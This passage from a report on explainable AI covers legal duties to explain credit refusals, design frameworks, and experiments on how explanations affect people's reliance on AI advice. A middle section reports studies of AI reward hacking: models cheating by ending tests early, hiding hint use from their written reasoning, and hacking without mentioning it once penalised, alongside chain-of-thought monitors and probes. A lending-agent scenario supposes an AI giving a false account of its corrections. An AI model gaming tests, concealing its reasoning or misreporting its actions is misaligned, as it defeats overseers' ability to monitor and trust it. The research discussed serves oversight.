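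Article 86 may be harder to use because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that were in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could argue that its current model is outside Article 86 now and will remain so after December 2027 unless someone significantly redesigns it. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed specific sections and chose not to postpone Article 86. The text supports both arguments, so a lender would be wise to prepare these explanations now.

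### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American law is narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and a refusal notice can either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty applies whether a person or a model makes the decision, so American lenders were selecting reasons from scoring systems long before SHAP was introduced.

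Regulation B comes with official interpretations that deal with scoring in surprising detail:

- "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.
- No fixed number of reasons is necessary, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

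The last rule permits the kind of bare list, with no direction of change, that Cheon and colleagues warn about.

The interpretations also suggest two ways to pick the reasons, each with its own reference case. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. In the lending example, the applicant loses 4.5 points on missed payments and one on income against the average for all applicants, so missed payments come first. Now suppose that people who only just passed have, on average, an income of $50,000, 1.5 missed payments and three years in their job, for a score of 8.5. Against them, the applicant loses two points on income and 1.5 on missed payments, so income comes first. Both methods are acceptable, and a careful lender would name both factors.

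The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gave lenders further advice on AI in two circulars. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders who used complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons, and could not excuse themselves by saying a model was too opaque to explain. The second, in 2023, warned against choosing the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn in the same action.

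The withdrawal didn't change the Act, Regulation B or its official interpretations. Under Regulation B, ticking the closest reason on a form is not enough if the lender used a different factor, so much of the second circular's guidance still holds. The first circular's conclusion also follows from the regulation, which has no exception for models that are hard to explain. But lenders have lost a plain statement of how the regulator reads the rules, and applicants have less assurance that it will enforce them that way. Consumer lawyers may still cite the old documents in court, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how to do so (NCLC, 2025).

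### The British framework

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, is closer to a design manual. It is guidance and not a statutory code, so following it is voluntary, although the data protection law behind it is binding. It starts with six types of explanation:

| Type | What it covers | What the refused applicant might learn |
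|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Two missed payments counted most |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and who can review a decision | Whom to call for a human review |
| Data | What data the organisation used, and how | Where the record of missed payments came from |
| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether the person received equal treatment | How similar applicants fared |
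| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | How often people it rejects would have repaid, if the lender can estimate this |
| Impact | Possible effects on the person and on society | How a refusal might affect later applications |

Each type has two parts. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation designed and managed the system well, and an outcome-based explanation deals with a particular decision. For fairness, the lender might describe its checks for bias in the process-based part and compare this applicant with similar people in the outcome-based part. The fairness explanation could reveal the pattern that puts nearly every 22-year-old at a disadvantage.

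Five contextual factors help a team decide which types to put first:

- **Domain:** the setting or sector. People expect different explanations from a hospital and from a bank.
- **Impact:** how seriously the decision could affect someone. Serious effects call for more on fairness and safety.
- **Data:** what kind of data the system uses. People may want to change or dispute a record of their behaviour, but a tumour scan gives them less to argue with.
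- **Urgency:** how quickly someone has to act. A person who must act at once needs to know that the system is safe and reliable.
- **Audience:** who will read the explanation, how much they know, and whether they are vulnerable.

The guidance then sets out six tasks, which run from planning to delivery:

1. **Choose the priority explanations.** In most cases these include rationale and responsibility. The lender would probably add data, because the applicant may want to dispute a missed payment.
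2. **Collect and prepare the data with explanation in mind.** The lender records where each missed payment came from, so that it can later answer a challenge.
3. **Build a system that can supply the explanations.** This includes choosing a suitably interpretable model, and adding post-hoc methods if the team can justify an opaque one.
4. **Translate the model's results into reasons.** Somebody has to turn "−4.5" into a sentence about missed payments and check that it makes sense.
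5. **Prepare the people who will use the system.** Loan officers learn its limits, and why people can trust a computer too much or too little.
6. **Decide how to build and present the explanation.** The guidance favours layers, with the priority explanations first and the others available on request.

The second and third tasks are the framework's main advantage over procedures that begin once a model exists. A lender that never recorded the source of its data can't produce a data explanation afterwards, whichever method it uses. The framework is weaker at making choices, because its factors give a team things to consider but no way to settle conflicts between them, such as when a decision is both urgent and serious. There are also 12 possible explanations (six types with two parts each), so a cautious organisation could easily send applicants all of them. The guidance uses a cancer diagnosis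 to illustrate the tasks but doesn't test whether the resulting explanation helps a patient.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that allow more automated decisions. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. After the Act became law in June 2025, the ICO put its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions under review. A team can still use the guidance's explanation types and tasks for planning, but should take the legal duties from the new Act.

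### When 36 jurors preferred accuracy

The guidance stresses domain partly because of two citizens' juries that the ICO and a patient-safety research centre organised in Coventry and Manchester in 2019. In each, 18 members of the public met for five days, heard from expert witnesses and discussed the evidence before voting. Van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in *Trading off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021).

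The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme. For each use, they chose among three imaginary systems. The first gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, the second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

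In the two medical cases, the jurors favoured accuracy over explanation. A wrong diagnosis or a badly matched kidney could kill a patient, and they also thought accurate systems would make services more efficient. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more, because explanations could help people improve their prospects and help staff find and correct bias.

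The juries did not consider a lending case, but recruitment is fairly similar. A rejected job applicant and a refused borrower can both apply again, and both may suspect unfair treatment. It would be reasonable to expect similar votes on loans.

The votes of 36 people can't give precise estimates of public opinion, and five days of discussion produce more considered opinions than most patients or applicants will have. More importantly, the jurors could not choose a system that was both accurate and readable, although *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that such systems are often possible. The votes therefore show what people would give up if forced to choose, and a team should first check whether it faces that trade-off. A preference for accuracy in stroke diagnosis also doesn't justify leaving the doctor without an explanation, since the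 doctor may need one to notice when the system is wrong.

### Principles and standards that anyone can adopt

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a short set of voluntary principles, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They can apply to any system:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
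- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The second and third principles can conflict, since an applicant would not understand a fully accurate account of several hundred decision trees. NIST accepts that different audiences need different levels of detail, but leaves the balance to the designer. The third principle concerns the accuracy of the explanation, not of the decision. An explanation can correctly give a model's reason for rejecting a reliable borrower, even though the rejection was a mistake.

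Under the fourth principle, a system should also report when it can't handle a case, a duty that credit law doesn't clearly state. In NIST's example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it can't find a bird. A lender's model might similarly decline to score someone who has just moved from abroad and has no local payment record. Without such a limit, the model could treat the empty record as perfect or very bad, then generate a tidy explanation for the result.

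*ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, describes what different groups, including developers, policymakers and end users, want from explanations, and which methods can serve those aims at each stage of a system's life. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard. This one can give a lender and its supplier shared terms for a contract, but following it would not show that a particular refusal letter is lawful.

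### Writing to the refused applicant

The lender could send several different letters about the same refusal. No court has ruled on these exact letters, so the answers below are predictions. The GDPR column assumes that no human took a real part in the decision. The Article 86 column assumes that the article applies and that the GDPR doesn't already provide the same right.

| Explanation | US reasons for refusal | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
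|---|---|---|---|
| "You scored 5 and needed 8." | No, a low score is not a specific reason | No, it doesn't say what data counted | No, the main elements are missing |
| The scoring formula alone | No, it doesn't pick out the principal reasons | Doubtful, since the applicant has to work out what it means | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| "Missed payments; income." | Yes, if these were the principal reasons | Probably not, because it doesn't say how they counted | Partly, but it omits the system's role |
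| "With an income of $55,000, you would have got the loan." | No, it leaves out missed payments | Possibly, if the lender also says what data it used | Partly, but it omits the system's role |
| "With one missed payment fewer, you would have got the loan." | Probably, though income may need a mention | Possibly, on the same condition | Partly, but it omits the system's role |

The formula is a borderline case in Europe. The Court rejected complex formulas, but this one has only three terms, so a lender could argue that a short worked calculation is intelligible. The formula alone would still be a poor explanation for anyone who doesn't know that income is measured in tens of thousands of dollars.

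One letter could probably satisfy all three sets of rules:

> A computer system scored your application, using your income, your missed payments and your time in your current job. The main reason for the refusal was your two missed payments. Your income also counted against you. With one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan. If our record is wrong, or you want a person to review the decision, you can call us.

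An American lender would have to add the standard notice about credit discrimination. Under the British framework, the letter covers rationale, data and part of responsibility, and could link to the rest. It also meets NIST's first three principles if it is true and applicants can understand it.

The letter doesn't tell the applicant how to get a loan next year, and none of these laws clearly requires it to. Many of the lists in which Cheon and colleagues found "reasons without recourse" could be lawful in the United States. A lender that wants to help could add that a raise to $55,000 in the current job would also have been enough.

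If the lender replaces its formula with several hundred decision trees, the team can no longer derive these sentences from the formula. It would have to rerun the application through the trees, first with one missed payment removed and then with the higher income, and send only the sentences that prove true.

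## What changes when the AI system converses or acts on its own?

The lender's team could write that refusal letter because its system calculates one number from three inputs. Anyone can change an input, rerun the model and see whether the score reaches 8. A large language model, which generates text in reply to a request, has no fixed list of inputs or outputs. Suppose the refused applicant pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks what to do next. The reply may be five paragraphs long, and any of them could be wrong. A feature attribution method could calculate how much each word of the question influenced each word of the reply, but the applicant couldn't tell from a thousand such numbers whether the advice was sound.

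The applicant can also write back, so a team can't decide in advance what the explanation will say. Some language models now work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. An agent may take dozens of steps between the request and the result, and an explanation of the result can leave out the step that went wrong.

The source of the explanation changes too. A developer runs SHAP separately to explain a model made of decision trees, whereas a chatbot gives reasons itself, usually without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, think this behavior probably comes from training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer long answers. They call these reasons explanations in the everyday sense, meaning that they support the answer but may not describe how the model arrived at it.

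### Stated reasons, written reasoning and internal evidence

People use the word "explanation" for three things that a designer should keep apart:

| | What it is | What it can support | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The reasons a model gives in its reply | A check of the answer itself, if the reader can verify the reasons | Whether these reasons led to the answer |
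| Written reasoning | Text the model generates while working on a problem, before it replies | A search for mistakes or shortcuts that the model writes down | Whether anything it left out affected the answer |
| Internal evidence | Measurements of activity inside the model | A test for a known pattern, whatever the model writes | A reason that most users could judge |

A scenario in *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) shows the limits of an AI system's stated reasons. David tells a travel assistant that he is on a budget, likes the outdoors and is bringing a child. When he asks about its recommendation, the assistant says it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because of the child and his love of the outdoors. David can't tell whether his preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant came up with these plausible reasons afterwards.

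He can still use the stated reasons to decide whether the park suits his family. To find out whether mentioning the child affected the recommendation, someone would have to repeat the conversation without the child. They would have to do this several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the same park came up just as often, the child probably wasn't a deciding factor. This test is similar to rerunning the lender's trees with one missed payment removed, but it is slower and less certain.

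Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, seems closer to a record of how the model worked. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how complete that record is by slipping hints about the answers into questions for the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model switched its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). So if the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor had no influence.

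But written reasoning is useful for catching problems that do appear in it. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that cheated by ending software tests early, so that its code seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of this cheating, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warn that it may be fragile because development choices can weaken it.

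Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the terms in the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

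These figures imply a large rise in unmentioned hacks. If the total number of hacks grew by the same 26%, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run, after Google stopped applying the penalty to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

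A product team with good intentions could do similar damage by training a model to write reasoning that customers find reassuring. The text might become more pleasant to read but a worse guide to what the model is doing. It is safer to leave the written reasoning alone, keep it for developers and auditors, and write a separate explanation for customers.

Internal evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it as the model works. Such probes might have caught some of the silent hacks in Google's run, though that would need testing. A probe can flag a pattern it was trained to find, but it can't show a user why the model took the shortcut or what a better answer would be. Dhar and colleagues' tables suggest probing as a method for validators,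 which seems right here too. Probes need access to the model's internals, so a lender that rents its chatbot from another company may not be able to use them.

### When good reasons support a wrong answer

Most users see only the stated reasons, so designers need to know how those reasons affect people's judgement. Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person got a general factual question, a factual question about health or law, and a maths problem. One factual question was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. They could message ChatGPT as often as they liked and open the sources it gave, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. Participants took contradictions as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable, and they looked for sources to check the details.

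The researchers then tested these features in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so they could control what each one contained. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Every participant saw every combination of these features.

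Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had a consistent explanation or none. A contradiction is a helpful clue because readers can spot it without knowing the subject. If a response listed three Olympics in Paris and two in Tokyo, then concluded that the cities had hosted the same number, anyone could see that something was wrong.

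The finding about contradictions is less certain than the other two. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. These contradictions arose naturally and were not added by the researchers to otherwise identical responses, so the three explanations may also have been unconvincing in other ways.

Explanations and sources also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. If users stop asking once they feel satisfied, conversation may not correct a chatbot's mistakes. Participants saw only one prepared response to each question, so the experiment can't show what they would have learned by asking more.

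The refused applicant could easily be misled in this way. Suppose the chatbot advises taking a new job at $55,000 because lenders reward higher incomes. The reason is true, but the advice is bad because changing employers would leave the score at 5. Another paragraph about the importance of income would only make the advice more persuasive. If the lender published its formula, a link to it would give the applicant a chance to find the mistake.

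Kim and colleagues recommend providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies, and testing both with users before release. However, they cite an evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and another study in which people rarely clicked on the links. A system could detect inconsistencies by putting the same question to the model several times, and tell the user if the answers disagreed. This would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

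### Explanation as an exchange

Miller argued that explanation is social, and a chatbot makes it easy to put this into practice. Mathur and Desai think researchers have not gone far enough, because most work on conversational explanation treats the conversation as a way to deliver an explanation that already exists. They argue that timing, tone, the system's apparent personality and the history of the conversation affect what a person understands. They call their proposal Human-Centered Conversational XAI.

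Besides David's trip, they describe two cases. In the first, Margaret, who is 72 and lives alone, uses an app that tracks her symptoms and medication. One evening it suggests that she talk to her doctor about something. She asks what prompted the suggestion, and it replies with a block of figures: fatigue on five of the last seven days, average blood pressure of 142/91, and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the reply twice, puts the phone down, and doesn't mention it at her next appointment.

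Kimi, a student, keeps getting the same kind of algebra problem wrong. An AI tutor tells her for the third time to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. The instructions are correct, but Kimi's mistake is about which term to isolate first. A human tutor would notice the pattern, ask what she was thinking and try something else.

Kimi's case is the better argument for studying whole conversations. The tutor's explanation is fine when read alone, and the problem appears only in the sequence of errors. Margaret's case is less clear, because a single sentence in plain language might have been enough. Mathur and Desai concede that the technical wording may have added to her confusion, but they put more weight on the app's failure to pace the information or check whether she was following.

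A gentler reply also has to include the difficult information. The app could say, "You've been tired on most days this week and your blood pressure is a bit high. It also looks as if you've missed some of your tablets. Shall we write this down for your doctor?" A system designed to be agreeable might not mention the missed tablets to avoid upsetting her, even though they may be what her doctor most needs to know about.

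Mathur and Desai end with questions for researchers rather than instructions for designers:

- How should researchers study an explanation that develops over several turns?
- Does the same explanation work differently when a warm or an authoritative system gives it?
- How can a system respond to needs that change during the conversation?
- How can a study capture an explanation's effect within a real conversation?
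- What would it mean to judge whether an explanation is appropriate as well as accurate?

They built no system and ran no experiment. The scenarios are composites based on earlier research, so they can illustrate a problem but can't show how common it is or whether a conversational design would solve it. David's scenario also gives a reason not to judge such designs by how natural they feel. The assistant remembers what he told it and answers in a friendly way, and he is satisfied, but he has no way to know whether the reasons it gives are true.

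### Explanatory AI and the nurses behind it

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary XAI, which explains how a model arrived at an output, from what they call Explanatory AI, which explains why a recommendation makes sense to the person who has to act on it. An Explanatory AI system might translate another model's output into terms a nurse can use, or explain a subject such as wound care without reference to any other model.

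The researchers reviewed theories of explanation and then did fieldwork in German home care, where they interviewed and observed six nursing staff with different qualifications and language backgrounds during their normal shifts. They also interviewed six AI experts from their own professional network. They used this material to derive five requirements, each with two design principles, and drew a mock-up of a phone app for each pair of principles.

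| Requirement | Two principles | Mock-up |
|---|---|---|
| Help people make sense of a recommendation | Offer both quick help and teaching; reason from professional knowledge | A wound-care assistant with the options "Help me now" and "Teach me why" |
| Communicate through narrative and dialogue | Give a connected account; answer follow-up questions | A documentation assistant that asks the nurse for missing details |
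| Be plausible in context | Ground explanations in the field; check them more strictly as the stakes rise | A medication checker that consults a drug database and the patient's blood-clotting result |
| Adapt to the person | Adjust the language and difficulty; offer text, speech and pictures | A lesson on blood glucose for a trainee, in Hindi or English |
| Limit mental effort | Reveal detail in layers; put what matters for the decision first | A shift-handover screen with urgent cases at the top |

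The field notes support several of these principles. Staff often read only the first sentence of a long text. They tolerated more detail on quiet evening shifts, and one described going "on autopilot" after ten shifts in a row. Some avoided documentation because they feared making language mistakes, and newly immigrated staff often hesitated to ask questions. Several people wanted help in the tone of a colleague, and one asked for a system that would "talk like a human being, not like a manual".

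The notes are weaker support for the broader claim that nurses don't need to know how a model works. Meske and colleagues report that none of the six ever said they wanted to understand an algorithm. But many of their requests were about the job itself, such as videos on how to apply a bandage or help with wording a report. People have little reason to ask where an AI recommendation came from until they see one that surprises them. The researchers also acknowledge that six people working in one kind of care can't represent nurses in general.

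Meske and colleagues rule out David's kind of explanation, even if it seems "plausible in context". They separate plausibility from four other criteria: whether the explanation matches the evidence it claims to represent, is factually true, agrees with professional knowledge, and helps someone act responsibly. A system may leave out details but must not invent reasons. In the lending example, a letter that mentioned only the missed payments would be incomplete but faithful, while one that blamed the size of the loan would be false, however reasonable it sounded, because the formula ignores loan size. If a system can't verify an explanation, it should by default withhold it, mark it as unverified, or show the source material instead.

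This rule is easiest to apply when a separate model made the decision, because the team can compare the explanation with that model. When the system explains a subject by itself, the team has to compare the explanation with its sources. That comparison can show whether the sources support advice about a wound dressing, but not why the language model gave it. The support probably matters more to a nurse choosing a dressing, but a developer investigating repeated bad advice would need evidence of what caused it.

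The principles can also conflict. Simplifying a text for a trainee may remove a warning that an experienced nurse would know to look for, and a layered screen may hide the most important caveat. Meske and colleagues recognise both problems and leave designers to balance the principles in each setting. They also cite research by Papenkordt and colleagues in which numerical explanations could help people notice errors, verbal ones encouraged more reliance, and combining the two increased blind trust. These findings complicate the common advice to put a sentence beside a chart, including the hospital chart in Dhar and colleagues' example.

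None of these principles has been tested in a working system. The researchers checked the mock-ups against their own principles, but neither nurses nor outside experts evaluated them. Meske and colleagues say they have no evidence that Explanatory AI improves understanding, decisions or safety. A design team can use their fieldwork for ideas about what to build for home-care staff, but would then have to test whether those ideas work.

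### Explaining an agent before, during and after a task

In the mock-ups, the systems answer or advise, and a nurse makes the decision. An agent can make changes itself, so its actions need explaining as well as its answers. Suppose the lender asks an agent to check last month's refusals for missed payments recorded by mistake, correct the records and rescore the applications. In the refused applicant's file, the agent deletes one of the two missed payments. The score becomes 8 − 3 + 3 = 8, and the agent drafts an approval letter.

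SHAP can faithfully explain the new score by showing that one fewer missed payment adds three points compared with the old record. But this doesn't help a loan officer who wants to know why the agent deleted the missed payment.

The agent tells the officer that it corrected the record because a bank statement shows that the payment arrived on time. The officer can open the statement and check the date. If the date is right, the correction was justified, but the agent may not have looked at the statement before it changed the record. To find out, the officer needs the action log, where the surrounding software records every file the agent opened and every change it made. If the log shows that the agent deleted the payment first and searched for a statement afterwards, its account was false, even though the correction happened to be right. The officer would then have good reason to check its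 other corrections.

The log shows what the agent did but not what it was trying to do. The agent's written reasoning may help with this, as it did for the monitor in the OpenAI research. For example, it might contain a plan to clear as many files as possible. But given the experiments by Anthropic and Google, reasoning that mentions no shortcuts isn't proof that the agent took none. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

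What the officer needs also changes as the task goes on:

| Moment | What the officer may want to know | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which records can the agent change, and what counts as a mistake? | The permission settings and the written instructions |
| During | What is it about to change, and on what evidence? | The old value, the new value and the document, side by side |
| After | What did it change, what did it skip, and where did it fail? | The action log, with a link to each document |

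The entries come from working through one case, so a team would have to check them with its own loan officers. The team could use Liao and colleagues' procedure, but would need to add questions about actions, since the question bank is about predictions.

Before the task starts, the officer should rely more on the permission settings than on the agent's written plan, because the agent can depart from its plan but can't edit a record that the software blocks it from changing.

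An agent should also explain itself before any step that is hard to undo. The timing rules in XAIR, the framework for smart glasses, don't cover this case. Under XAIR, a system that has the user's attention explains itself unprompted if the user is surprised, the output is unfamiliar or the model is uncertain. Deleting a missed payment might meet none of these conditions, because the officer expects corrections and has seen many of them, and the agent may be confident. But once the approval letter goes out, the lender can't easily take it back.

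If the agent found 400 possible mistakes and an officer had to approve each correction, the officer would soon start clicking without reading, much as the tired nurses skipped long texts. The lender could let the agent correct a record by itself when an independent check finds a document with a matching account number and date, and send the officer only the doubtful cases. The lender would also need to review a sample of the automatic corrections, since the independent check could be wrong too.

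The cases the agent left alone also deserve attention. If the agent misses a mistake in an applicant's record, the applicant gets no letter and has no way to know that anyone reviewed the file. If the officer asks why the agent didn't correct this applicant's other missed payment, the agent could reply that it found no evidence of a mistake. That would be literally true even if the agent had never looked, so the officer should check the log for a search before giving the applicant that reason.

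## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A loan officer can find an explanation clear, trust the system more because of it, and then approve the wrong loans. Whether explanations "work" therefore depends on which outcome a study measures. There are five main ones:

| Outcome | How researchers might measure it with loan officers |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Officers rate how clear and useful the explanation is |
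| Trust | Officers rate how far they believe the system |
| Understanding | Officers predict what the system would recommend for a new applicant |
| Appropriate reliance | Researchers count how often officers follow right advice and reject wrong advice |
| Decision quality | Researchers count how many final decisions are right |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the fourth outcome. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An officer may use a system they distrust because the bank requires it, or trust one mainly because it tends to agree with them.

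### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose an officer decides 100 applications with a system that gives the right advice on 70 of them. The officer can only approve or refuse, so rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision. These invented figures show the officer's work with and without explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
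| Right advice followed | 60 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Right decisions | 60 + 18 = 78 | 66 + 3 = 69 |

With explanations, the officer trusts the system more and makes better use of its right advice, but also accepts nearly all of its wrong advice and makes nine fewer right decisions. Following the system's advice every time would have led to 70 right decisions.

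If the advice were right 95 times out of 100 and people behaved the same way, explanations would raise the number of right decisions from about 84 to about 90. In this example, explanations help only when the system is more than about 85% accurate. An explanation that merely makes people more likely to follow advice can therefore improve decisions in a trial with a very accurate system but worsen them when a lender uses it with a weaker one.

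Counting how often people follow advice can also overstate the advice's influence. An officer who had already decided to refuse an applicant would appear to follow advice to refuse, even though the advice made no difference. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer approach, in which people decide first, then see the advice and may change their minds. Researchers then calculate relative AI reliance, which is how often people correct an initial mistake when the advice is right, and relative self-reliance, which is how often they stick to a right decision when the advice is wrong.

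*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used both rates to study several explanation interfaces. Participants who trusted the system more accepted more of its corrections but also gave up more of their own right answers, and the two effects cancelled out. Greater trust and a feeling of better understanding partly explained why the interfaces increased over-reliance (following wrong advice).

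### Early experiments on reliance

Earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the human-AI team. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspected that the AI's accuracy had made explanations look more useful than they were, so they used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. More than 1,500 people recruited online judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

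People working with the AI could get better results than either could alone, but explanations didn't add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and Kim and colleagues later found the same effect with chatbot replies.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing as a way to change how people use AI advice. Cognitive forcing means designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer. In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for an ingredient high in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

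These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. An average result can therefore hide differences between audiences, such as a smaller benefit for the people who most need help.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that most explanations fail to reduce over-reliance because people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain by being right. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. Explanations could reduce it when they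 made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. In an everyday example from Raees and Papangelis, people have more reason to check AI advice about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet.

This account suggests why a SHAP chart may do little to help a loan officer decide. The chart shows that missed payments took 4.5 points off the score, but the officer would have to redo much of the assessment to find out whether a refusal is right. With a link to the payment record, the officer could check the payments in seconds and might find that both were missed during one hospital stay.

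The findings of Raees and Papangelis's review are broadly consistent with these experiments. Cognitive forcing and second opinions improved appropriate reliance, while feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect. But each finding is based on only one to three studies, so a good feature-based explanation might still help.

### What recent trials add

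Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three small studies with two kinds of task. In the first, 27 people tried to identify the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each.

| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
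| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. Participants saw on screen that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done better by copying its answers. In a second study, 100 people in five groups solved similar puzzles. Written explanations, heatmaps or the AI's probabilities did not make people significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone.

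The third study gave different results. Eighty people each answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was right about six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

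The AI-written explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. The effort account fits this result. A reader can spot the step that fails in a written argument about a logic question, but checking a description of a visual pattern means going back to the picture and solving the puzzle. Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The difference in results between puzzles and logic questions is tentative. Each group in the LSAT study had only 20 people, and each person saw only four wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues ran the two tasks as separate studies with different AI models, so some of the difference could come from one model explaining better. They also report the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, which may be a copying mistake.

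*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is a stronger test of context because it varies context within one experiment. It compared four explanation conditions on two datasets, one from a census and one about students, over 6,400 decisions. With both datasets, the explanation condition changed how often people followed the AI but had no significant effect on their accuracy. Both people and the AI were more accurate with the census data.

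This counts against the idea that any change of context changes an explanation's effect. But the two prediction tasks are probably far more alike than a law exam and a visual puzzle. The experiment also shows how easily wording can influence people without helping them.

### What the meta-analyses found

Single experiments can mislead, so several researchers have pooled results from many. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

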